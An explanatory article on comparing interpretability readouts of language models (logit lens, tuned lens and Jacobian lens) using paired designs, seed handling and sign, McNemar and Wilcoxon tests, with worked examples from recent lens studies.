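# Comparing interpretability readouts with paired tests, and what results from few seeds can support

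## What a readout is and what it means to compare two of them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To get from the text to the prediction, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One kind of tool they use, called a readout or lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words.

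Different lenses often give different lists for the same activation. To choose between two lenses, researchers apply both to the same prompts and count how often each ranks a known word higher. These counts are easy to make but much harder to interpret, and published results disagree. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and found that it did better than the older logit lens on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it did worse at every layer of GPT-2 small, a far smaller open model. The two comparisons differed in what they counted as the right word, which explains at least some of the disagreement.

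### Layers, the residual stream and the vocabulary

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of every token it can take in or produce. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give way to a majority, have vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens.

For each token position, the model keeps a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer of the network adds an update to this vector. Part of the update (attention) brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest comes from processing the information already at that position. In the early layers, the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, but by the last layer it contains what the model needs to predict the next token.

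A comparison can go wrong if the two readouts number layers differently. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a public collection of fitted lenses, "layer ℓ" means the vector that leaves block ℓ. The collection's maintainer got conventions like this wrong four times, and each time the numbers looked plausible.

Two fixed operations turn the last vector into a prediction. The first is a normalisation, written norm, which in most current models multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and divides the whole vector by its overall size. The second uses the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is found by multiplying its row and the normalised vector entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and the division in norm affects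 all tokens alike, so a token's rank depends on a single sum of products, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains.

That place is the token's rank, its position when all vocabulary tokens are sorted from highest score to lowest, with 1 the best. Some sources count from 0, including the GPT-2 post and *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the Jacobian lens on open models. With vocabularies this large, rank 100 is still within the top 0.04 to 0.08 percent. The target token is the one a good readout should rank first, and a researcher has to choose it before looking at any readout.

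### Three lenses

All three lenses below take a vector h from an intermediate layer and end by applying the model's own norm and W_U. They differ in what they do to h before that.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does nothing to it:

`softmax(W_U norm(h))`

This is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no fitting, but it assumes that an early layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer, which the architecture doesn't require. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and that earlier layers can rotate, amplify or mix the information.

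The tuned lens puts an affine map in front, meaning a matrix A and a constant vector b, with a separate pair for each layer:

`softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))`

Researchers train A and b so that the lens output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the training objective as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

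The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its matrix from the network's own derivatives. Nudge one number in h slightly, and the numbers in the final layer's vector move slightly too, both at the same position and (through attention) at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average:

`J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t`

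`softmax(W_U norm(J h))`

Each layer has its own J, which is not trained to predict anything. On any one prompt, the Jacobian mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say some word with how that prompt uses the direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian across a thousand unrelated prompts to isolate the general tendency.

The published code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that it sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. If prompts have equal length and the average runs over all pairs of positions, summing only multiplies J by a constant, which norm divides out.

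A made-up example shows how the three can disagree. Each vector has two numbers, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "spider" and (0.8, 0.8) for "eight". We set h = (1, 0.2) and ignore norm.

- The logit lens scores "the" at 1, "eight" at 0.96 and "spider" at 0.2, so "spider" has rank 3.
- Suppose that the later layers on average swap the two numbers. Then J h = (0.2, 1), and "spider" has rank 1 under the J-lens, with a score of 1.
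- Suppose that training has produced a tuned lens with A equal to the identity and b = (3, 3). The scores are now 4 for "the", 3.2 for "spider" and 5.76 for "eight". The final answer comes first, and it would do so for any h whose numbers lie between −1 and 1.

The last of these can occur in practice. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was in effect the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from b alone, so the tuned lens was ignoring the activation at those layers.

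The logit lens is a special case of the J-lens. If J is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, then J h is h and the second formula becomes the first. This gives a simple test of an implementation. Both *JLence* and the GPT-2 post ran it and found a maximum difference of exactly zero between the two lenses.

At the final layer the substitution happens by itself. The derivative of the final vector with respect to itself is I at the same position and zero at every other position. Summing over target positions therefore gives J = I. Averaging over all pairs of positions in a prompt of S tokens gives I times 2/(S+1), which is the value that *JLence* measured, and norm removes the factor. Either way the two lenses produce the same ranking at the last layer, whatever the model or the prompt. A tie there is no evidence that the lenses are equally good, and counting that layer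 in a comparison only adds ties. (The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 differentiates the second-to-last layer's vector instead of the last one's, so for that lens the forced agreement comes one layer earlier.)

### One prompt through the layers

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows one prompt through Gemma-3-4b, an open 34-layer model from Google. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A good continuation requires two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight legs. The word "spider" is not in the prompt.

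Under the logit lens, the lower layers give continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The token "spider" enters the top eight only after layer 26, and "eight" enters at layer 29. Under the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" move up at layer 25. So at layer 23, the unspoken concept of a spider has rank 1 under the J-lens and rank 9 or worse under the logit lens.

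"Spiders" and "spider" are different tokens, so a proper comparison has to specify in advance which token to use or how to combine several. Otherwise, a researcher can pick for each lens whichever form gives it the best result. *Silent Dissent* defines the rank of a named entity as the best rank among the first tokens of its content words. Concepts that span several tokens are hard to handle under any rule. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens's best match for "photosynthesis" was the fragment "phot".

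*The Jacobian lens*, an interactive web page that runs on the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B, tracks the rank of the English token for "season" on a French prompt, "La saison après l'été est l'" (the season after summer is). The English token is not in the prompt, but it reaches rank 2 under the J-lens around layers 16 and 17 of 24. Under the logit lens, it ranks 999 or worse in the same layers. The display stops at 999, so the size of the gap is unknown.

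Each of these examples is a single prompt that somebody chose to show, so neither can establish which lens is better. But they do show what the basic observation is. It consists of two ranks, one from each lens, for the same model, prompt, position, layer and target token.

### Two kinds of target

So far the target has been a concept that the model should compute on the way to its answer. The other common target is the model's own next token, which is convenient because the model produces one for any text, while an intermediate concept needs a prompt designed around it.

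The choice of what to score lenses against can reverse their ranking. Gurnee and colleagues tested them on Sonnet 4.5 against both intermediates and the model's next-token distribution. For intermediates, they built six sets of prompts in which the target was neither in the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens beat the other two lenses on all six, and the tuned lens trailed. Against the next-token distribution, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network, behind the logit lens. One prompt in the same work shows the reason fairly clearly. Its answer is "red", and its unspoken intermediate is Mars. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward (on a scale where 100 is full depth), with "Mars" further down its list, so it predicts the output very well but hides the intermediate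 step.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor next-token score as a feature. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, likewise cautions against reading its output as a next-token prediction. The main test in the GPT-2 post used that target, the model's top next token on 60 held-out prompts, so its result agrees with one half of the Anthropic findings and doesn't contradict the other. The choice of target doesn't fully explain the J-lens's loss, because it also lost on tokens one to five places further ahead, where a lens that averages over later positions might be expected to do well.

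The kind of target also doesn't decide the outcome by itself. *JLence* tracked "Paris" on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. There, "Paris" is both the next token and an answer the model has to work out. On the open model Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked it first by layer 25, while the logit lens did so only at layer 31.

Choosing an intermediate target assumes that the model actually uses that concept to reach its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on a similar spider prompt. When they swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of trials. In the other 30 percent, the model may not have used the concept, or it may have stored it along a direction that the J-lens misses.

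### Seeds, steps and four statistical terms

A seed is the number that fixes a source of randomness, so that a program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs. In work on lenses the word can refer to any of the following:

- The pretraining seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training texts.
- The fine-tuning seed fixes the random choices in a later round of training on narrower data.
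- The lens-fitting seed fixes which texts go into the average J, or the random choices in training a tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports tuned lenses from a single seed and labels the result exploratory, partly for that reason.
- The prompt-sampling seed fixes which prompts a researcher draws from a larger pool.
- The decoding seed fixes which tokens come out when a model samples its text from its own probabilities.

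"We used three seeds" is almost meaningless unless the researcher specifies the kind of seed. Results from three decoding seeds on one model don't show how a second model, trained from scratch, would behave.

"Step" is also ambiguous. It means the point at which a researcher takes the readout, which can be a training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) or a generated token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, takes readouts at 11 points across the input, the reasoning and the output. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole noisy or masked text over several passes, a step can be one denoising pass. Layers are not steps in any of these senses, since a single step contains all the layers.

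The null hypothesis is the claim of no difference that a test may reject. Here it is usually that each lens is equally likely to rank the target higher on a new prompt. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range produced by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95 percent of repetitions of the study. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size rejects the null hypothesis when a real difference of a given size exists.

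## What to pair: prompts, seeds and fitted lenses

Some prompts are hard for every lens. When the model barely uses the target concept, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens will both rank it low, so each lens's average depends on how many such prompts the researcher happened to draw. A paired design scores both lenses on the same prompts and analyses the differences, which removes the effect of difficulty that both lenses share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likens an unpaired comparison to comparing exam marks from different years, where a higher mark may only reflect an easier exam.

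### Why pairing helps

Let A and B be the scores of two lenses on one prompt. The score could be the base-10 logarithm of the target's rank, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten in rank. The variance Var(A) is the average squared difference between A and its mean. The covariance Cov(A, B) is the average product of the two scores' differences from their means, and it is positive when prompts that are hard for one lens tend to be hard for the other.

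Write a and b for those distances on a given prompt. The difference A − B then lies a − b from its own mean, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over prompts gives:

`Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)`

If each lens gets its own separately drawn prompts, the covariance term is zero. With n pairs, the average difference has a standard error of √(Var(A − B)/n), which is roughly how far it typically falls from the average over unlimited prompts.

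If both lenses have variance 1, their covariance equals their correlation ρ, and the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the difference | Standard error with 50 prompts | Prompts needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 0.24 | 300 |

At a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the number of prompts needed by a factor of ten. At 0.5, it halves the variance, as in the table. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the 0.5 case for two language models and mistakenly reports a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9; Miller's formula gives 1/12.

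The formula has to use variances. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend pairing, but their appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, the sum of the two standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1 that sum is 2, while the correct value is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. Anyone who used the appendix's version would credit pairing with a gain even at a correlation of zero. (The main text of the same paper adds variances, correctly.)

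Pairing makes the comparison worse in the last row of the table, where the correlation is negative and prompts that suit one lens tend to be bad for the other. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens did best on unspoken intermediates and the tuned lens did best on next tokens, so a prompt set that mixed the two could produce a negative correlation.

Even then, pairing is the better choice for lenses, because both can read the same activation. A researcher with 100 prompts can apply both lenses to all of them, for a variance of 2(1 − ρ)/100, or give 50 prompts to each lens, for a variance of 2/50. The first variance is never larger, since 1 − ρ is at most 2. The unpaired design can only have the lower variance when the second score takes as much work as the first, for example when each score needs its own training run. If the data are already paired, ignoring the pairs doesn't remove a negative correlation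 and makes the estimated standard error too small.

Lens comparisons also avoid a source of noise in ordinary benchmarks, where a model that samples its answers can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Pairing on questions doesn't remove this noise. According to Wang, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test, and by 8 points in a paired one. If the researcher also averages over many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. A lens applied to a fixed text needs no such averaging, because the same text produces the same activations and therefore the same ranks.

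Pairing also works with three or more lenses, where the usual method is repeated-measures analysis of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this method is equivalent to the paired t-test when there are two systems.

### Pairing on a seed

The same algebra applies when the two arms of a comparison share a seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. The arms differed in whether the government could pay a universal basic income. For each of three government goals (raising output, reducing inequality, or both), Sharma ran both arms under each of 22 seeds. The seed fixed the starting conditions, the random shocks and the randomness in learning.

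Outcomes in the two arms were correlated across seeds, at 0.92 to 0.99 for output per person and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. Under the combined goal, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039, with a paired 95 percent interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the arms as independent gave the same estimate, but the interval of −0.097 to 0.018 included zero. For output, the independent interval was ten times as wide as the paired one.

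When the two arms have similar variances, a comparison from r paired runs is about as precise as one from r/(1 − ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. For wealth inequality under the combined goal, the correlation is 0.963, so 44 paired runs are equivalent to nearly 1,200 independent ones. The published intervals suggest roughly 900.

Sharma explains the high correlations by proposing that the seed steers learning towards one of a few tax regimes, and that basic income only causes adjustments within that regime. The data fit this explanation fairly well for output, where the median gap between arms with the same seed was 6 to 15 percent of the variation across seeds. They fit it less well for wealth inequality, where the gap was 50 to 70 percent.

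For pairing by seed to help, the seed must control the main sources of variation and must control overlapping parts of the process in both arms. Otherwise, the correlation between the arms shrinks, and so does the gain from pairing. The evidence comes from one simulator and one kind of intervention, so this condition is a better guide for work on lenses than the size of the gain.

### What two lenses can share

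Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens has a fitting seed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* fits J on a thousand prompts sampled at random from text that resembles pretraining data. Another sample would give a slightly different J, and some targets would change rank.

If a researcher keeps the test prompts fixed and refits the J-lens many times, the logit lens's scores don't change. Their covariance with the J-lens's scores across refits is therefore zero, and all of the fitting noise stays in the difference. Using the same prompts, model and generated text for both lenses doesn't reduce this noise, and a researcher can only measure it by refitting on fresh samples. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of contexts in the average and found that their qualitative results held. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much individual ranks vary between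 samples of the same size.

Two fitted lenses can also share a fitting corpus. A researcher can fit a tuned lens and a J-lens on the same set of texts, then repeat this with new sets, which gives one pair of lenses per corpus. Sharing a corpus also makes the comparison fairer. If the tuned lens were fitted on news and the J-lens on computer code, a difference between them might come from the texts.

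Whether the shared corpus also reduces variance depends on Sharma's condition. A corpus with a lot of legal text might help both lenses on legal prompts. But the tuned lens uses the texts to match the model's outputs, while the J-lens uses them to average derivatives, so the correlation could be weak. Fitting some lenses also involves other random choices. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a variant, the J++-lens, that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters with k-means and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. Since k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres, this lens depends on a clustering seed as well as its corpus.

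Comparisons across models are harder to pair, and using the same seed number in both is not enough. For the decoding seed, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied samplers that in effect draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the token's log-probability and choose the token with the highest total. If two models use the same random numbers, each token gets the same draw in both. In tests on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, this reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75 percent. The proofs cover single-token answers, and for questions with more than two options, the proofs also require the models to make similar predictions.

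The method assumes that the models share a vocabulary. If they don't, the 500th random number belongs to one token in the first model and to an unrelated token in the second, so the two runs don't share sampling noise even when they use the same seed. Comparing two lenses on one model avoids this problem, because the researcher can generate the text once and apply both lenses to it.

Pretraining seeds raise the same issue. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. In one experiment, they trained each copy further on text with swapped gender pronouns and compared the retrained model with the original. Bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 for the originals and from 0.0 to 0.4 for the retrained models, so the two groups overlapped. Comparing each pair, they still found an average drop of 0.16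 (p = 0.001).

Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. They analysed these as unpaired, since the new models share no parent with the others and any matching by number would be arbitrary. Similarly, Bouthillier and colleagues expect little gain from sharing an initialisation seed between different architectures, although they see no harm in it.

| Source of randomness | Logit lens and J-lens, one model | Tuned lens and J-lens, one model | One kind of lens, two models |
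|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Pretraining | Shared | Shared | Shared only if the models have a common parent checkpoint |
| Decoding | Shared if both read the same text | Shared if both read the same text | Needs one vocabulary and the same random draws |
| Fitting corpus | Affects the J-lens only | Can be shared | Can be shared, with a separate fit for each model |

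The last cell needs separate fits because an average Jacobian is specific to one checkpoint, as noted in *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models.

### The unit of replication

The unit of replication is whatever a repeat of the study would draw afresh, and the sample size is the number of those units. Suppose a researcher reads 60 prompts at 24 layers with both lenses. This produces 1,440 pairs of ranks, but the sample size is 60, because a repeat of the study would draw new prompts and read them at the same 24 layers.

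The unit to pair depends on the claim. If the claim is that the J-lens beats the logit lens on prompts like these in this model, the unit is the prompt. For a claim about J-lenses fitted in a certain way, the unit is the fitting corpus, and for a claim about models trained in a certain way, it is the pretraining run. A data set with 60 prompts, one fitting corpus and one pretraining run therefore has a sample size of 60 for the first claim and 1 for the other two.

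Sometimes even single prompts are too small a unit to treat as independent. A researcher might write ten templates and fill each with six country names. The six prompts from one template will probably succeed or fail together, so the number of independent draws is closer to ten than to sixty. Miller measured the effect of such grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error for an Anthropic model was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34, about three times as large, after allowing for the shared passages.

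### Averaging over seeds or over prompts

A study with several seeds produces a table with one row per prompt and one column per seed. Each cell holds the difference between the two lenses. The three common ways to analyse the table give the same average difference when it is complete, but they estimate its uncertainty differently because each uses a different unit of replication.

Take 100 prompts and four J-lenses, each fitted on its own corpus, and compare them with the logit lens. Suppose that the J-lens leads by 0.25 on the log-rank scale, which means ranks about 1.8 times better. Each cell's departure from the true average has three parts:

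- a prompt effect, the same across a row, with variance 1
- a seed effect, the same down a column, with variance 0.04
- a leftover specific to the cell, with variance 1

The variance of the overall average is then 1/100 + 0.04/4 + 1/400 = 0.0225, and its standard error is 0.15. The seed effect contributes as much to this total as the prompt effect, despite its much smaller variance, because it is averaged over only four seeds.

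| Analysis | Values in the test | Typical standard error | Lead in standard errors | What the result speaks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over seeds, then test over prompts | 100 | 0.11 | 2.2 | New prompts, these four fits |
| Average over prompts, then test over seeds | 4 | 0.11 | 2.2 | New fits, these 100 prompts |
| Pool every cell | 400 | 0.07 | 3.5 | No real population |
| Allow for both | 100 prompts and 4 fits | 0.15 | 1.7 | New prompts and new fits |

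A t-test on 100 values needs a mean difference of about 2.0 standard errors to reach p < 0.05, so the first analysis finds a significant difference. The second analysis has only four values and doesn't find one, because it needs a mean difference of about 3.2 standard errors.

In *InPars-Light*, Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the first analysis on models that rank search results. They trained each model with three seeds, averaged each query's score over the three, and ran a paired t-test over the queries. When they switched the first round of training for one model to queries from all their collections, its average score on 50 queries about COVID-19 fell from 0.818 to 0.695, a significant drop. But one of the three runs had failed to train properly. With the best seed for each version, the scores were 0.831 and 0.826, and the difference was no longer significant. The original result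 was correct for the average of those three runs, but the test could not measure how often a new run would fail.

Testing over seeds doesn't account for how results would vary with other prompts, so it suits a researcher who cares only about a particular list of prompts, such as a fixed set of audit questions. Wang argues that this is rare, since people usually want to know about the ability the questions test.

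Pooling the cells is wrong for either purpose because each prompt appears four times and each fit a hundred times. It would be valid if every cell came from a new prompt and a new seed. Miller makes the same objection to pooling repeated answers to one question.

To allow for both sources, Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples the study's seeds and test items, with replacement, and recomputes the average difference each time. The spread of the results estimates the total uncertainty. They applied it to their unpaired comparison of 25 models on each side, with 60 occupations as test items. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. So the evidence was strong that new models would show the difference on the same 60 occupations, but weak that new models would show it on new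 occupations.

Decoding seeds differ from fitting and training seeds, which affect every prompt in their column. A decoding seed normally produces a separate random answer for each prompt. As Wang notes, these answers are then independent across prompts, so the columns have no effect of their own. Averaging over decoding seeds and testing over prompts therefore accounts for noise from both. *U-Space* used three decoding seeds, although its comparison of layers uses only seed 42.

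Many lens comparisons use a single fitted J-lens, so their table has only one column. That fit affects the result, but no analysis of the table can separate its effect from a real difference between the methods.

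## The sign test and other paired tests

The sign test is the simplest way to analyse paired ranks, because it depends only on which lens ranked the target higher in each pair. John Arbuthnot applied the same idea to London's birth records in 1710. Boys had outnumbered girls in each of 82 years, which would almost never happen if each year were a fair coin toss.

### Counting winners

The ranks below are invented for one layer and 12 prompts, and they are all powers of two to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column gives the J-lens's lead in doublings, so a lead of 3 means the logit lens's rank was 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large.

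| Prompt | J-lens rank | Logit lens rank | Winner | J-lens lead, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | tie | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | J-lens | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | J-lens | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | J-lens | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | J-lens | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | J-lens | 2 |
| 8 | 32 | 128 | J-lens | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | J-lens | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | J-lens | 3 |
| 11 | 8 | 64 | J-lens | 3 |
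| 12 | 1,024 | 4 | logit lens | −8 |

The test has three steps:

1. Note the winner of each pair. Here the J-lens wins nine, the logit lens wins one, and two are ties.
2. Drop the ties, which leaves m = 10 pairs.
3. Compare the count with m tosses of a fair coin. If k is the smaller number of wins (here 1), the exact two-sided p-value is:

`p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)] / 2^m`

C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of m. The factor of 2 adds the equally lopsided results in favour of the other lens. If the formula gives more than 1, p is set to 1. For the table, p = 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024 = 0.021.

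The null hypothesis of the sign test is that each lens has an even chance of winning any pair that isn't a tie. This can be true even when the lenses have different average ranks or dissimilar readouts. For example, it is true if one lens wins half the prompts by a factor of a thousand and loses the other half by a factor of two. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so the p-value is too small when prompts share a template.

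### Why the test suits ranks

Ranks are heavily skewed. Most of the J-lens's ranks in the table are below 10, but one is 1,024, and in a real vocabulary it could be 200,000. The J-lens had the better rank in nine of the ten pairs that weren't tied, but that one prompt raises its average rank to 91, compared with 23 for the logit lens. Without that prompt, the averages would be 6 and 25.

The sign test counts prompt 12 as one loss, however large the loss was. It also gives the same result for raw ranks, their logarithms or any other scale that preserves their order, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether moving from rank 2 to rank 1 matters as much as moving from 2,000 to 1,000.

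The sign test ignores the size of each win, however. If the differences follow a bell curve, it needs roughly 1.6 times as many pairs as a t-test to detect the same effect. For some distributions with many extreme values, it needs only half as many pairs as the t-test.

### Ties

Some ties carry no information. The J-lens and the logit lens must tie at the final layer if both end with the same normalisation and unembedding, even when the J-lens was fitted on another model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models trained to have hidden quirks, fitted its lenses on ancestors of those models but used each quirky model's own unembedding, so its last-layer readouts still matched exactly. Researchers should exclude such a layer before they count anything, as *Silent Dissent* does. Keeping it would not change a sign test, which drops ties, but it would pull an average difference across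 layers towards zero.

A tie at rank 1 is a real observation, since both lenses did as well as possible. Dropping many such ties can make a rare difference look general. Suppose both lenses give rank 1 on 980 of 1,000 prompts and the J-lens wins 18 of the other 20. The sign test gives p = 0.0004, and the J-lens wins 90 percent of the decided pairs. But it did better on only 1.8 percent of all prompts, and worse on 0.2 percent. Readers can see this only if the researcher reports the number of wins, losses and ties.

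Splitting the ties evenly between the lenses would hide fairly strong evidence about the prompts where the lenses differ. The count would become 508 to 492 and the p-value 0.64.

Ties can also come from the way ranks are recorded. If a tool stops counting at 999, two ranks recorded as 999 may in fact be far apart. The researcher should then recover the full ranks or report these ties separately.

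### The smallest p-value and the number of prompts

If one lens wins all n pairs, k is 0 and the formula reduces to:

`p = 2^(1−n)`

No result from n pairs can give a smaller p-value.

| Unanimous pairs | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

The sign test cannot reach p < 0.05 with five or fewer decided pairs. Six pairs are enough if they all have the same sign. With one loss the test needs nine pairs, and with two losses it needs twelve.

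These minimums are enough only if a study is lucky. To plan a study, a researcher must assume a win probability, which is the chance that the better lens wins a new pair, excluding ties. The next table gives the smallest number of decided pairs at which the exact test has 80 percent power at the 0.05 level.

| Win probability | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 199 |
| 0.7 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 20 |

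Power doesn't rise smoothly with the number of pairs, because the number of losses the test allows is a whole number. At a win probability of 0.8, power is 80 percent with 20 pairs, 73 percent with 22 and 84 percent with 23. With ten pairs, power is 38 percent, so a study that small will usually miss even an advantage this large.

Ties increase the number of prompts needed. If the lenses tie on half the prompts, a study that needs 49 untied pairs needs about 98 prompts in total.

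### Yes/no outcomes and the Minerva-7B comparison

Many lens studies record only whether the target reached a cutoff such as the top ten, so each prompt is a hit or a miss for each lens. McNemar's exact test drops the prompts on which the lenses agree and applies the sign test to the rest, which statisticians call discordant pairs.

With a cutoff of 10, the J-lens has nine hits in the invented table and the logit lens has seven. Three prompts are hits for the J-lens only and one is a hit for the logit lens only, so p = 2 × (1 + 4)/16 = 0.625. The cutoff reduces the number of decided pairs from ten to four, because a win no longer counts when both ranks are on the same side of 10.

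Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used this test on Minerva-7B, a language model trained mostly on Italian and English. They took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways. One prompt asked how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. The model accepted the falsehood on 29 of the 125 prompts. For each error, Davide and Collovà checked whether the true answer (here, Paris) reached the top ten in layers between 61 and 94 percent of the model's depth. If it did, they called the answer suppressed, because the model represented it but didn't say it.

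The J-lens found 25 suppressed answers and the logit lens found 21. The published counts give this table:

| | Logit lens: found | Logit lens: missed |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens: found | 21 | 4 |
| J-lens: missed | 0 | 4 |

All four discordant prompts favour the J-lens, so p = 2 × 1/16 = 0.125, as Davide and Collovà report. This is the chance that four fair coin flips all land the same way, and it is the smallest p-value that four discordant prompts can give. They accept that this test alone doesn't establish the gap, although elsewhere they write that the J-lens "strictly dominates" in these layers.

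They contrast this result with the first third of the network, where the J-lens alone found six answers and the logit lens alone found four, which they interpret as noise. But both splits are compatible with the two lenses being equally likely to find an answer the other misses (p = 0.75 for the early layers), and the results for both sets of layers come from the same prompts. There is therefore only weak evidence that the J-lens's advantage is specific to the later layers.

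The four discordant verdicts also depend on the cutoff. On these prompts, the true answer had rank 8 or 9 under the J-lens and rank 17 to 21 under the logit lens. Any cutoff from 9 to 16 produces the same four disagreements, but a cutoff of 25 would remove them all. Across all 125 prompts, the two lenses ranked the true answer differently on 14. A sign test on those ranks would have had 14 untied pairs, but its result would describe a difference on only 11 percent of the prompts.

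The prompts also may not be independent, since the 29 errors involve only 21 facts, and one fact (which organ filters the blood) accounts for four of the errors. If two of the discordant prompts concern the same fact, there are at most three independent pairs, and p cannot be lower than 0.25.

The exact test is somewhat conservative because so few p-values are possible with a small sample. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared it with several alternatives and recommended the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. This lowers the Minerva-7B p-value from 0.125 to 0.0625, still above 0.05. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a study of software that labels medical papers, uses mid-p whenever there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs. But its printed formula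 subtracts only half the correct amount and would give 0.094 here.

### Tests that use the size of each difference

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight. The researcher drops tied pairs and ranks the remaining differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction. Equal differences each get the average of their ranks. In the invented table, the three leads of one doubling each get rank 2, the leads of two doublings get 5, the leads of three get 8, and the logit lens's win gets 10.

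The places of the J-lens's losses therefore add up to 10. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all 1,024 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely, and 45 of them give a total of 10 or less. So p = 2 × 45/1,024 = 0.088. Using raw ranks instead of doublings changes the order of the differences slightly and gives p = 0.084.

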